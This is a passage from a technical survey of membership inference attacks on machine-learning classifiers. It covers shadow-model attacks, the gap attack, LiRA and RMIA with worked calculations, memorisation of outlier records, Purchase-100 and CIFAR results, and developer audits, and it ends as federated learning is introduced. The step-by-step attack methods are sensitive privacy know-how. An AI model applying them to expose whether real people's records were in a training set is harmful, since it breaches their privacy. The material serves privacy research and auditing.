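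Salem and colleagues used the Bangkok location data as shadow data to attack a Purchase-100 model on Google's service. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.78, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 when the shadow data came from Purchase. These figures imply that the share of non-members wrongly identified as members doubles, from about 10% to about 20%. But this attack needs no queries to build its shadow data, while hill climbing needs 156 per record. Salem and colleagues add that a provider charges for each query and might notice millions of them, and that hill climbing is only practical for tables of yes-or-no entries.

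Truex and colleagues studied what an attacker with limited resources should prioritize. They used logistic regression throughout and added noise either to the shadow records or to the record under test. Noise in the shadow records made little difference, especially on the Purchase tables. Noise in the record under test reduced the attack's accuracy more, although the attack was still about as accurate when the attacker had to guess a tenth of the record. As they added shadow records, accuracy stopped improving after about 700 on Purchase-20 but was still rising on Purchase-50 at the largest size they tried. They advise attackers to first make sure the person's record is accurate, then collect as many shadow records as possible, and give the accuracy of those shadow records the lowest priority.

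Random noise is a mild mismatch, however, and more recent tests have found larger effects. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) uses CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Every individual attack did significantly worse when the shadow data came only from CIFAR-10 and the target's data only from ImageNet, even though both had the same ten classes.

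The mismatch is most severe when the attacker has no examples of a class at all. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of auditors who want to check whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse. The law prevents these auditors from holding such images, so they cannot train shadow models on them. Thaker and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad categories as classes. They left one category at a time out of the shadow data and then tested images from it. LiRA, another shadow-model attack, caught on average 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, barely better than guessing.

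A model that has never seen a class gives it a probability of practically zero. The attacker compares the target's confidence with that of the shadow models, so if the shadow models have never seen a class, any confidence from the target looks like evidence of membership, and the attack labels non-members as members too. The attack failed on rare classes in the hill-climbing experiment for a related reason. In both cases, the shadow models had few or no good examples of the class.

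Thaker and colleagues got better results without shadow models. They trained a single model to predict from an image how high the target would score it if it were a non-member, and classified images that scored higher than predicted as members. This identified 3.8% of members at the same false-positive rate. On the Texas hospital data, with ten of the 100 classes missing, the method identified up to twice as many members as a shadow-model attack.

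Salem and colleagues' finding that their attack transfers between unrelated datasets does not contradict this. Their attack model does not use the class and relies on a general pattern in the three highest probabilities, so a missing class matters less. That pattern is strong when the target is badly overfitted, as their CIFAR-100 network was, with a generalisation gap of 78 percentage points. Under those conditions, almost any shadow data works.

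### What happens at low false-positive rates

Nearly all of these comparisons use accuracy, or precision and recall at a single threshold. Carlini and colleagues re-ran the original attack against image classifiers that generalised better than those of 2017, and measured how many members it identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They used 256 shadow models and let the shadow data overlap with the target's, which should make the attack slightly stronger than the original.

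| Target's data | Attack accuracy of the shadow-model attack | Attack accuracy of the low-loss attack | TPR of the shadow-model attack at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 59.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 78.0% | 1.6% |

The low-loss attack, which trains no shadow models, was about as accurate as the shadow-model attack on CIFAR-10 and more accurate on CIFAR-100. At the low false-positive rate, it identified no members, so the shadow models helped there, but not much for the compute needed to train 256 of them.

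Newer attacks, such as LiRA, still use shadow models. They use them to estimate how the target should respond to one particular record if it is a non-member, and sometimes also if it is a member. Each shadow model gives only one such response, so the attacker needs many. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) compares current methods using 10 shadow models for some, 128 for others and 256 for LiRA. Salem and colleagues' finding that one shadow model is enough therefore applies to attacks that judge all records by the same rule.

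*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks. It also concludes from the success of the simplified attacks that the signal lies in the statistical difference between the outputs for members and non-members, and that a complex attack model adds little.

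## Why does a classifier give its training records away?

Training lowers the model's loss on its training records, the members, by pushing it to give a high probability to each member's own class. The loss on non-members falls only if the patterns the model learned from members also apply to them. A network with enough parameters can reach a low loss on members without lowering its loss on non-members at all. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that standard algorithms reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when every picture has a random label. Random labels contain no pattern, so this accuracy cannot carry over to new pictures.

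Training also continues to act on a record after the model has its label right. Suppose a network gives the correct class of a Purchase-100 customer a probability of 0.6. The label is right, but the loss is still 0.51, and further passes over the data may raise the probability to 0.99, where the loss is 0.01. A similar customer outside the training set may stay at 0.6. Both labels are correct, and only the confidence differs. (The same pull shows in the gradients, the changes to the parameters that each record calls for, which some attackers can see.)

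### The gap attack

The simplest attack ignores confidence. The attacker labels a record a member if the model predicts its true class and a non-member if it does not. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. It catches members at a rate equal to the training accuracy, and it wrongly flags non-members at a rate equal to the test accuracy. On a test set that is half members and half non-members, therefore,

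attack accuracy = ½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × generalisation gap.

The attacker's advantage, which is TPR minus FPR, is the gap itself.

Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss that cannot exceed some bound B. Their attacker looks up the record's loss and answers "non-member" with probability loss / B. For non-members, the average chance of that answer is the average loss on unseen records divided by B. For members, it is the average training loss divided by B. The advantage is the difference between the two:

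advantage = (average loss on unseen records − average loss on training records) / B.

If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, then B is 1, the attacker is running the gap attack, and the advantage equals the generalisation gap. The theorem does not directly cover the loss that developers normally train with, because that loss has no upper bound. But the 0-1 loss is enough to show that any classifier with a generalisation gap leaks membership to an attacker who knows the record's true class and can make one query.

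The gap attack is, however, a poor way to identify individual members. When the classifier's test accuracy is 0.66, the attack flags about two thirds of non-members, and the attacker has no threshold to raise to reduce these false positives. If one in ten candidate records is a member, only about 14% of the flagged records are members.

### How well the rule fits Purchase-100

Shokri and colleagues trained a Purchase-100 network with 256 hidden units and a test accuracy of 0.66. Their attack was 0.66 accurate when the attacker saw only the predicted label. They do not report this network's training accuracy, but if it was close to 1, the formula gives an attack accuracy of 0.67. If it was 0.99, the gap attack would have a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.66), or 0.60. They measured the same recall and precision. They suggest that their attack model also used which wrong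 class the network assigned to a record, because the network mislabels members and non-members differently. The gap between training and test accuracy is enough to explain the results, so the wrong-class information probably added little.

With the full prediction vector, the attack's accuracy rose to 0.92. The gap attack already catches almost every member, so nearly all of the improvement comes from non-members, for whom the false-positive rate fell from about 0.66 to about 0.15. Confidence lets the attacker tell a member from a non-member that the model classifies correctly. An attacker who saw only the top class and its probability still reached 0.89 accuracy, so most of this information is in that one probability.

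*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* tested the rule on a larger Purchase-100 network with 20,000 training records. The network's training accuracy was 0.981 and its test accuracy 0.791, so the formula predicts 59.5% accuracy for the gap attack, and the measured accuracy was 60.1%. An attack model that used the whole probability vector reached 60.6%, while a single threshold on the probability of the true class reached 64.5%. The other probabilities therefore seem to help an attacker little, and may even lower the attack's accuracy.

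Using confidence scores raised accuracy by only about four percentage points in this case, compared with 26 for Shokri and colleagues. The paper concludes that no attack does much better than the gap attack. On all its datasets except one of handwritten digits, the best attack's lead over random guessing was less than 1.5 times the gap attack's. This limit does not hold for every model, since Shokri and colleagues' attack beat random guessing by 42 points, compared with 16 for the label alone. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who used the same set-up with 10,000 training records, measured 67.1% accuracy for the gap attack and 86.1% with the full confidence vector.

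*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) explains why attacks that use confidence often do only slightly better than the gap attack. Among the records that a network classifies correctly, members and non-members often have similar confidence, and the same is true among the records it gets wrong. Confidence differs overall mainly because non-members are more often wrongly classified, which the gap attack already exploits. To do much better, an attacker needs a model that is more confident about correctly classified members than about correctly classified non-members. The small Purchase-100 networks evidently have this property.

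Membership inference can still work when a classifier hides its probabilities and returns only labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues flipped randomly chosen entries of a Purchase record, asked for the label of the altered record, and repeated this 10,000 times. A record the model is confident about usually lies far from the boundary with other classes, so its label changes less often. The attack can therefore use the share of unchanged labels in place of the confidence. It was 87.4% accurate, slightly better than the attack that used the probabilities.

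### More classes and fewer records in each

Shokri and colleagues used Google's service to train a model on 10,000 records from each of the five versions of the Purchase data. In the table, the precision of the gap attack is calculated from the training and test accuracies, and the last column gives the measured precision of the shadow-model attack.

| Classes | Records per class (average) | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Precision of gap attack | Precision of shadow-model attack |
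|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.591 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.603 | 0.935 |

Up to 20 classes, the shadow-model attack does little better than the gap attack would. Between 20 and 50 classes, its precision jumps from 0.59 to 0.86, although the gap between training and test accuracy widens by only nine points. Shokri and colleagues do not explain this jump, but they suggest in general that a model with more classes has to extract more distinctive features from its data, and that a longer prediction vector gives the attacker more signals. A two-class model in effect returns one number, since its two probabilities add up to 1. Possibly Google's service, which may choose the type of model to suit the data, also switched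 types for the harder tasks.

The number of classes and the number of records per class change together in this experiment, so it cannot separate their effects. Shokri and colleagues' experiments on photographs come closer. A CIFAR-10 network with 250 training images per class gave a median attack precision of 0.78, while a CIFAR-100 network with about 200 per class gave 0.98. The number of classes therefore seems to matter in its own right, although the CIFAR-100 network was also more overfitted. Within a single Purchase model, the attack was generally less precise for classes with more training records and more precise for classes with a larger gap. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018), by Truex and colleagues, identifies the spread of records within a class as another factor, though not always the dominant one.

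Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, work out how class size affects the attack on a simplified classifier. It stores the average of each class's training records and compares new records with these averages. If a class has S records, adding one more moves the average by about 1/S of the distance between the average and the new record. The average also varies by chance, depending on which other records are in the class, and this variation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S. The attacker has to detect the shift caused by one record against this variation, and the ratio of the shift to the variation is proportional to 1/√S. Quadrupling the records per class therefore halves the attacker's advantage at a fixed false-positive rate.

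Tobaben and colleagues found a power law of the same form in real image classifiers built by adapting large pre-trained networks to new data. They caution that it may not hold for larger networks trained from scratch. Still, the principle that small classes leak more is relevant when developers spread data over many nodes, each with few records, and in gossip learning, where models can overfit to those records early on.

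### Why the gap is not the whole story

The gap between training and test accuracy can be a misleading guide to leakage, as in the models that Shokri and colleagues trained on Google's and Amazon's services. The Amazon model trained with more passes over the data also used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large parameters.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Median precision of shadow-model attack |
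|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.343 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, default settings | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, up to 100 passes | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.84 |

Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap leaks more, as expected. But the Google model leaks more than either, although its gap is much smaller and it classifies new customers better. The gap attack would be more accurate against the second Amazon model (about 0.75) than against Google's (0.67). Shokri and colleagues conclude that more overfitting means more leakage only among models of the same type, and that a model's structure also matters. The gap depends only on how often the labels are right, and two models with the same gap can differ greatly in how much more confident they are about members than about non-members.

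A developer can also increase the leak without widening the gap much. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained a Purchase-100 network to a training accuracy of 97.8% and a test accuracy of 87.5%. The best threshold on its outputs gave an attacker an advantage of 13.9 points, somewhat above the accuracy gap of 10.2. They then added label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.9 and shares the rest among the other classes. Test accuracy rose by a point and the gap barely changed, but the advantage rose to 16.4. They suggest that smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the predictions for training records.

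In another case the gap shrank while the leak grew. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without copies shifted by a few pixels. The shifted copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%, reduced the gap and weakened attacks that used only the original image. But an attacker who also queried shifted copies did better than before, because the network had trained on those copies too, and a gap measured only on the original images does not show this.

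Yeom and colleagues show that a model can leak far more about its training records than its generalisation gap suggests if someone tampers with the training software. For every training record, their program adds three scrambled copies, made with secret keys and given random-looking labels. To test whether a record was in the training set, an attacker who has the keys scrambles it in the same way and checks whether the model returns the expected labels. On handwritten digits, large enough networks had a generalisation gap below 0.02, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9, and test accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The gap therefore sets a lower limit on the leak but no upper limit.

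### Unusual records

Honest training can also leak a lot about a few people while the average gap stays small. Feldman defines how far an algorithm memorises the label of one training record as

memorisation = P(correct label if the record is in the training set) − P(correct label if it is left out),

where the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Averaged over the training set, memorisation equals the generalisation gap in expectation. A gap of 0.34 on Purchase-100 therefore means that being in the training set raises a record's chance of a correct label by about 34 percentage points on average. For a customer who resembles hundreds of others, the increase may be close to zero, because the model would get the label right anyway. For someone with an odd basket of goods, it may be close to 100.

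Feldman argues that a learning algorithm often has to memorise rare records to come close to the best possible accuracy. Many datasets have a few common kinds of record and a long tail of rare ones, so some kinds appear exactly once in a training set of n records. Memorising that single example helps if its kind makes up about 1/n of the population, because the kind will probably come up again. If the kind is far rarer, memorising the example is almost useless. One example does not show which case applies, so the algorithm does best by memorising it in both cases.

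A classifier can make many more errors if it does not fit training records that are the only one of their kind. In one of Feldman's calculations, the frequencies of the kinds follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training records, about 17% of the records are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best algorithm, which is wrong about 15% of the time.

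According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text support the theory, though it is unclear how far the formal results extend to more typical datasets. Memorising can also be harmful when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But not every memorised record is useful, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that a mislabelled record looks the same during training as a valuable example of a rare group.

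Purchase-100 probably has few mislabelled records, because its labels come from a clustering rule. But it has sparse classes, and presumably many customers near the border between two clusters. The other records are of little use for predicting the labels of customers in either group.

Attack experiments also suggest that outliers are easier to identify as training records. Khalil and colleagues found that the records that remained identifiable in networks that generalise well were often far from the centre of their class. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used this idea to choose targets. They passed candidate CIFAR-10 images through a network of their own, took the values in its second-to-last layer, and picked the images with the fewest close neighbours there. Attacks on these outliers were more precise than attacks on all candidates, except where the developer had used strong regularisation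 or differential privacy.

Tobaben and colleagues found that as classes get larger, the risk to the single most exposed record falls more slowly than the average risk, and they estimate that protecting that record adequately would take an extremely large dataset. Even TPR at a low FPR can fail to reflect the risk to such a record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a deliberately absurd program that reveals only whether one particular person is in the training data. In a test on 50,000 records, any attack on this program has a TPR at most 0.002 percentage points above its FPR.

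## How much stronger are attacks calibrated to each record?

Classifiers memorise unusual records more than ordinary ones, so a confidence of 0.99 can be strong evidence of membership for a Purchase-100 customer with an odd basket but weak evidence for an ordinary customer. An attacker who applies one threshold to all records treats both customers the same.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each of four photographs, they plotted the losses of models that had trained on it separately from the losses of models that had not. The photographs differed both in how well models did on them without training on them and in how far training on them lowered the loss. Some had a low loss whether or not the model had trained on them, and others had a fairly high loss even when it had.

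The low-loss attack is poor at identifying members because the records that pass a stricter threshold are mostly easy ones, and easy non-members are as likely to pass as easy members. It can still pick out non-members, because few records have a very high loss after the model has trained on them.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, short for likelihood-ratio attack, calibrates its test to each record x. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test that catches the most members at a given false-positive rate is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of getting this model if x was in the training set, divided by the probability if x was not. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network, so Carlini and colleagues replace the model with a single number, its confidence in the correct class of x, and estimate how that number varies. The attack has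 four steps.

1. Train shadow models on random samples of the population, so that half of them train on x (the in-models) and half do not (the out-models).
2. Ask each shadow model for its probability p for the correct class of x, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution, or bell curve, to the in-models' values and another to the out-models' values. This takes two means and two standard deviations.
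4. Query the target model with x, convert its probability in the same way, and divide the height of the in-curve at that value by the height of the out-curve. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, label x a member.

Step 2 converts the probabilities because they cannot exceed 1 and cluster just below it, so a normal distribution fits them badly. The converted values have no upper or lower limit, and Carlini and colleagues found that they were roughly normal. The conversion also spreads out high probabilities. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

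Fitting curves lets the attacker target very low false-positive rates. Ye and colleagues proposed a similar attack that counts out-models instead. For each record, it sets the threshold at the loss that only a given share of the out-models fall below. With 256 out-models, the smallest share it can count is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A fitted curve extends beyond the observed values, so it can give a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, provided that the tail has the shape of a bell curve.

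The attacker can use the same shadow models for every record in a table. If each model trains on a random half of the table, every record is in about half of the training sets.

### A worked case

Suppose the in-models' converted confidences for a customer have a mean of 6, the out-models' have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1.5. As probabilities, the two means are 0.998 and 0.953. The target gives 5.5, or 0.996. The likelihood ratio is

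exp(−(5.5 − 6)² / (2 × 1.5²)) / exp(−(5.5 − 3)² / (2 × 1.5²)) = exp(6 / 4.5) ≈ 3.8.

The observed confidence is 3.8 times as likely if the customer is a member. A second customer might have the same in-mean and standard deviation but an out-mean of 5.5, because the model does well on this record even without training on it. The same confidence then gives a ratio of 0.95, which is very slight evidence against membership.

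A ratio of 3.8 is far too weak to claim that a customer was in the training data. To limit false positives to 0.1% for the first customer, the attacker has to require a value of about 7.6, where the ratio is about 65. A model that trained on this customer reaches that value about 14% of the time. The second customer almost never produces a ratio of 65, whether or not the model trained on it. With a strict threshold, the attacker therefore claims membership almost only for records whose values change noticeably when the model trains on them.

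Calibration improves the attack much more at low false-positive rates than on average. On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, the calibrated attack by Carlini and colleagues reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the low-loss attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was 8.4%, compared with zero for the low-loss attack and 0.3% for the original shadow-model attack.

### Attacking without training on the record

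The attack described so far is the online version, and its weakness is that the attacker has to train new in-models on each new candidate's record. In the offline version, the attacker trains only out-models, in advance, and calculates how often a model not trained on x would be at least as confident as the target. For the first customer, 5.5 is 1.67 standard deviations above the out-mean, and about 4.8% of out-models would reach it.

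The offline attacker does not know how much training on a record would change the model's confidence. When an easy record such as the second customer's gets an unusually high confidence, the offline attacker counts it as evidence of membership, while the online attacker can see that membership would barely explain it.

Published results differ on how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one. Carlini and colleagues reported a TPR of 7.1% for the offline attack on CIFAR-10, close to the online 8.4%. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) ran the published code, got much weaker results, and noted that two other groups had too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also reports a larger gap on CIFAR-10, with a TPR of 3.3% offline and 10.3% online. The original offline figure is probably too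 high.

Both versions need many shadow models, because a standard deviation estimated from a few values is unreliable. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 64. With fewer, it is better to estimate a separate mean for each record but a single standard deviation for all records. With this change, the online attack came close to full strength with as few as 16 shadow models.

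### RMIA, which needs only a few shadow models

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their attack, RMIA (robust membership inference attack), for an attacker who can train only a few shadow models. The attacker divides the target's confidence in x by the shadow models' average confidence in x, to measure how much better the target does on x than a typical model would. The attacker then computes the same ratio for many other records from the population, and x's score is the share of those records with a lower ratio.

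For example, suppose the target gives x a probability of 0.95 and the shadow models give it 0.50 on average, so the ratio is 1.9. If 995 of 1,000 population records have a lower ratio, the score is 0.995. The score is easy to turn into a false-positive rate. A non-member is just another record from the population, so it has about a 0.5% chance of landing in the top 0.5%. (The full method can also require x to beat the other records by a set factor, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that small changes to this factor made little difference.)

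In the offline version, none of the shadow models has trained on x, so their average confidence is lower than if half of them had. The attacker scales the average up to compensate.

LiRA compares the target model's output on x only with other models' outputs on x. RMIA gets much of its evidence by comparing x with other records from the population, which requires querying models rather than training more of them. The number of population records can also be small. On CIFAR-10, the TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.01% was about 2.2% with 250 population records and 2.3% with 25,000, although the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

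Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUC and then the TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53, 0.5% | not possible | 0.69, 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.55, 1.0% | 0.67, 1.4% | 0.71, 2.9% |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.55, 1.4% | 0.72, 3.4% | 0.72, 4.2% |

With one shadow model, offline LiRA was barely better than guessing on average, while RMIA was already close to its best AUC. RMIA also held up better when the attacker trained the shadow models on different data from the target's, and when the non-members came from a different dataset.

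RMIA's advantage over LiRA mostly disappears when the attacker trains hundreds of models. The online versions of the two attacks had nearly the same AUC on all three datasets that Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested this way, and most of the differences in TPR were within the variation between target models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* cites a comparison in which LiRA identified substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. RMIA is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can train only a few models, but one who can train more than a hundred loses little by choosing LiRA.

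### Scores on Purchase-100

Carlini and colleagues also ran LiRA on the Purchase data, using 256 shadow models, each trained on half of the records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 0.0% for the low-loss attack, 1.4% for offline LiRA and 4.1% for online LiRA. At that threshold, the online attack flags members 41 times as often as non-members, but it misses 96% of members.

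Adding the parts of the attack one at a time showed what each contributed. Subtracting a threshold for each record, halfway between its average in-loss and out-loss, gave a TPR of 2.7%. Adding only the log(p / (1 − p)) conversion lowered it to 0.2%, and fitting the bell curves as well raised it to 4.1%. The drop probably occurred because the conversion stretches some records' values much more than others', which a halfway threshold ignores but a fitted standard deviation corrects.

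*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* repeated the test on the full table with 256 shadow models, each trained on about 98,700 records and used in turn as the target. It compared a plainly trained network with one trained with dropout and a stronger penalty on large parameters.

| | Plain training | Regularised training |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.7% | 96.7% |
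| Test accuracy | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Online LiRA, TPR at 0.001% FPR | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Offline LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.50% | 0.14% |
| One threshold for all records, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The online result for plain training is close to the original 4.1%, but the offline result is about a third of the original 1.4%. The single threshold does no better than guessing on either network.

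To test RMIA, Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 25,000 Purchase records. It correctly classified all its training records and 83.4% of unseen ones. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* reports that the attack identified 0.41% of the members, or about 100 customers, with no false positives. This result probably comes from the attack with four shadow models, because the review's figures for the other datasets match the results for that setting.

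The nearest figure for LiRA is the 0.52% in the table, about 500 of 98,700 customers, because at that setting the threshold, fitted to the target itself, classified no non-members as members. The two shares are similar, but RMIA needed far fewer models and had an easier target, with a generalisation gap of 16.6 points compared with 4.8, so the figures do not show which attack is stronger on Purchase-100.

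### Precision against a well-trained model

Regularisation cut LiRA's TPR on Purchase-100 by a factor of more than five at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at a cost of 1.7 points of test accuracy. It also lowered precision when the threshold came from shadow models, as it must for an outsider. With thresholds set this way for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the average precision of online LiRA was:

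| Members among the candidates | Plain training | Regularised training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 98.8% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 89.9% | 57.7% |

Even the 57.7% average precision overstates how far an attacker can rely on the result, because precision varies widely between targets (the standard deviation is 43 points). Each target has about 98,700 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.001% means about one false accusation per target on average. On the regularised network, the attack finds only about 19 members. When one candidate in 100 is a member, each false accusation counts 99 times as much as in a balanced test, so a single one reduces precision to 19 / (19 + 99), or 16%. With no false accusations, precision is 100%, but the attacker cannot tell which case applies.

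The results on photographs were similar. On CIFAR-10, stronger regularisation reduced online LiRA's TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network already trained on a larger image collection reduced the TPR to 0.5%, while test accuracy rose to 97.0%.

Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite trend among their CIFAR-10 models, where the more accurate ones were easier to attack. They also found pairs of models with identical generalisation gaps in which one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. The results of the two studies are more consistent when models are compared by confidence instead of accuracy. In the 2026 study, the plainly trained CIFAR-10 network had a generalisation gap of only six points, but its average loss was 71 times as high on unseen photographs as on training ones. Stronger regularisation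 reduced this ratio to 1.9. Across 41 configurations, LiRA's success rose with the ratio.

However, the ratio is only a rough guide for comparing datasets. The plain Purchase-100 network, with a ratio of 1.7, leaked more at this false-positive rate than the regularised CIFAR-10 network, with a ratio of 1.9.

### Does the attack flag the same records twice?

The same study ran the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the training records, among other things. A photograph counted as flagged in a run if LiRA, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, identified it as a training record for at least one of the models trained on it.

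For any two runs, about half of the photographs flagged in either were flagged in both. Of the 4,833 photographs flagged at least once across all 12 runs, only 367 (7.6%) were flagged every time. Small changes to the training settings reduced the overlap further. The study did not repeat this test on Purchase-100.

LiRA ranked the records more consistently from run to run. When the researchers ordered all 50,000 photographs by the gap between the ratios of their in-models and out-models, the rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.83. On average, 330 of the top 500 photographs in one run were also in the top 500 in another, and about 90% of the rest were still in the top 6%.

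Part of the instability therefore comes from the cut-off, because many records lie close to an extreme threshold and a little randomness in training moves them across it. The finding also concerns variation across training runs, whereas an outside attacker attacks a single trained model. A record that this model memorised is exposed, even if another run would have memorised a different one.

### Shadow models drawn from one table

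Jälkö and colleagues found another reason records look more exposed than they are. Researchers usually draw the training sets of all their shadow and target models from one fixed table, often taking half of it each time. Any two of these sets share many records, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh samples from the population would. Their confidences therefore vary too little, which makes the in-curve and out-curve look too distinct.

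If each set contains a share f of the table, the measured variance is about 1 − f times the true variance. With half the table, the true standard deviation is about 1.41 times the measured one. For the first customer in the worked case, the standard deviation would be 2.1 instead of 1.5, and the TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would fall from 14% to about 5%. This is the largest correction that could apply, because some of the variation comes from the randomness of training, which sharing records does not reduce. Jälkö and colleagues propose estimating the two parts separately. Both LiRA studies drew half of the table for each model, so their Purchase-100 scores are probably somewhat too high.

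### How realistic were the target models?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* compared the target models in 13 well-known attack papers with the best published classifiers for the same data. Of the 50 combinations of attack and dataset with a reported test accuracy, only 12 used a model within 5% of the best. None of the Purchase-100 and Purchase-100X models with a reported accuracy did. They ranged from 71% to 83.4%, while the review took 90% as the best available. Carlini and colleagues did not report the test accuracy of their Purchase model.

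The true shortfall is larger, because the plain network in the 2026 LiRA study by some of the same researchers reached 94.9%. Most of the older models were trained on only 10,000 to 25,000 records.

Under the review's criteria, an attack is a real threat only if it works on an accurate model that is not overfitted, has a precision of at least 95% when a tenth of the candidates are members, and takes less compute than training the target. No attack met all these conditions. LiRA's precision on Purchase-100 was 82%. RMIA had no false positives and so met the precision condition, but only when its threshold was fitted to the target itself, which an outsider cannot do.

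The condition on computing, by contrast, is strict. In the LiRA experiments, training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for one target model. That is 256 times the developer's computing, but many attackers could run a 29-hour job. The objection that the attack needs too much computing is stronger for large models.

### The case for calibrated attacks as audits

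Most of these doubts concern an outsider. A developer checking a model before release knows which records are members and how the model was trained, so they can train good shadow models and set the threshold directly. They want to know how much the model could reveal in the worst case, not to accuse anyone, and a weak attack would make the model look safer than it is. Carlini and colleagues argue that for this purpose an attack's strength matters much more than its speed.

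An attack can succeed far more often on one record than on average. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which the average true-positive rate was 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the true-positive rate for one record was 99.9%.

In an audit, a successful attack proves that the model leaks at least that much, but a failed one does not prove that it leaks nothing, because a better attack may exist. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* still recommends LiRA for estimating the most that an attacker with access only to the outputs could learn. Because results differ between runs, it advises developers to use the ranking of records and either take a generous share from the top or combine several runs, instead of trusting one list of flagged records.

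The critical review argues that audits of this kind exaggerate the danger and push developers towards protections that make models less accurate, which can be serious in medicine. This is a fair criticism of audits that test a small, overfitted stand-in. It applies much less when developers test the model they intend to release, trained on all their data, because the audit then measures the overfitting that outsiders could exploit.

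## What can an attacker see when training is spread over many nodes?

The attacks described so far target a model that one developer trained on one table. Training can also be spread over many nodes, such as thousands of phones or several hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' records. Each node trains on its own data and exchanges only gradients or model parameters. Many papers call a node a client, party or participant.

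Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that distributed training also changes who is likely to attack. A classifier trained in one place is mostly at risk from its users after release. When nodes train together, the people best placed to attack are those who run the server or one of the nodes, and they can begin during training. They have white-box access because nobody can train a model without its parameters.

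### Ways of spreading the training

In gradient sharing, each node calculates the gradient on a small batch of its own records. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give how fast the loss on the batch changes with that parameter. The node sends this list to a central server, which averages the lists from all nodes, moves the parameters one step in the direction that lowers the loss, and sends the new model back. A node with 10,000 records and batches of 100 therefore exchanges messages with the server 100 times in each pass over its data.

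Federated averaging needs far fewer messages, because the nodes train on their own for a while. One round has four steps.

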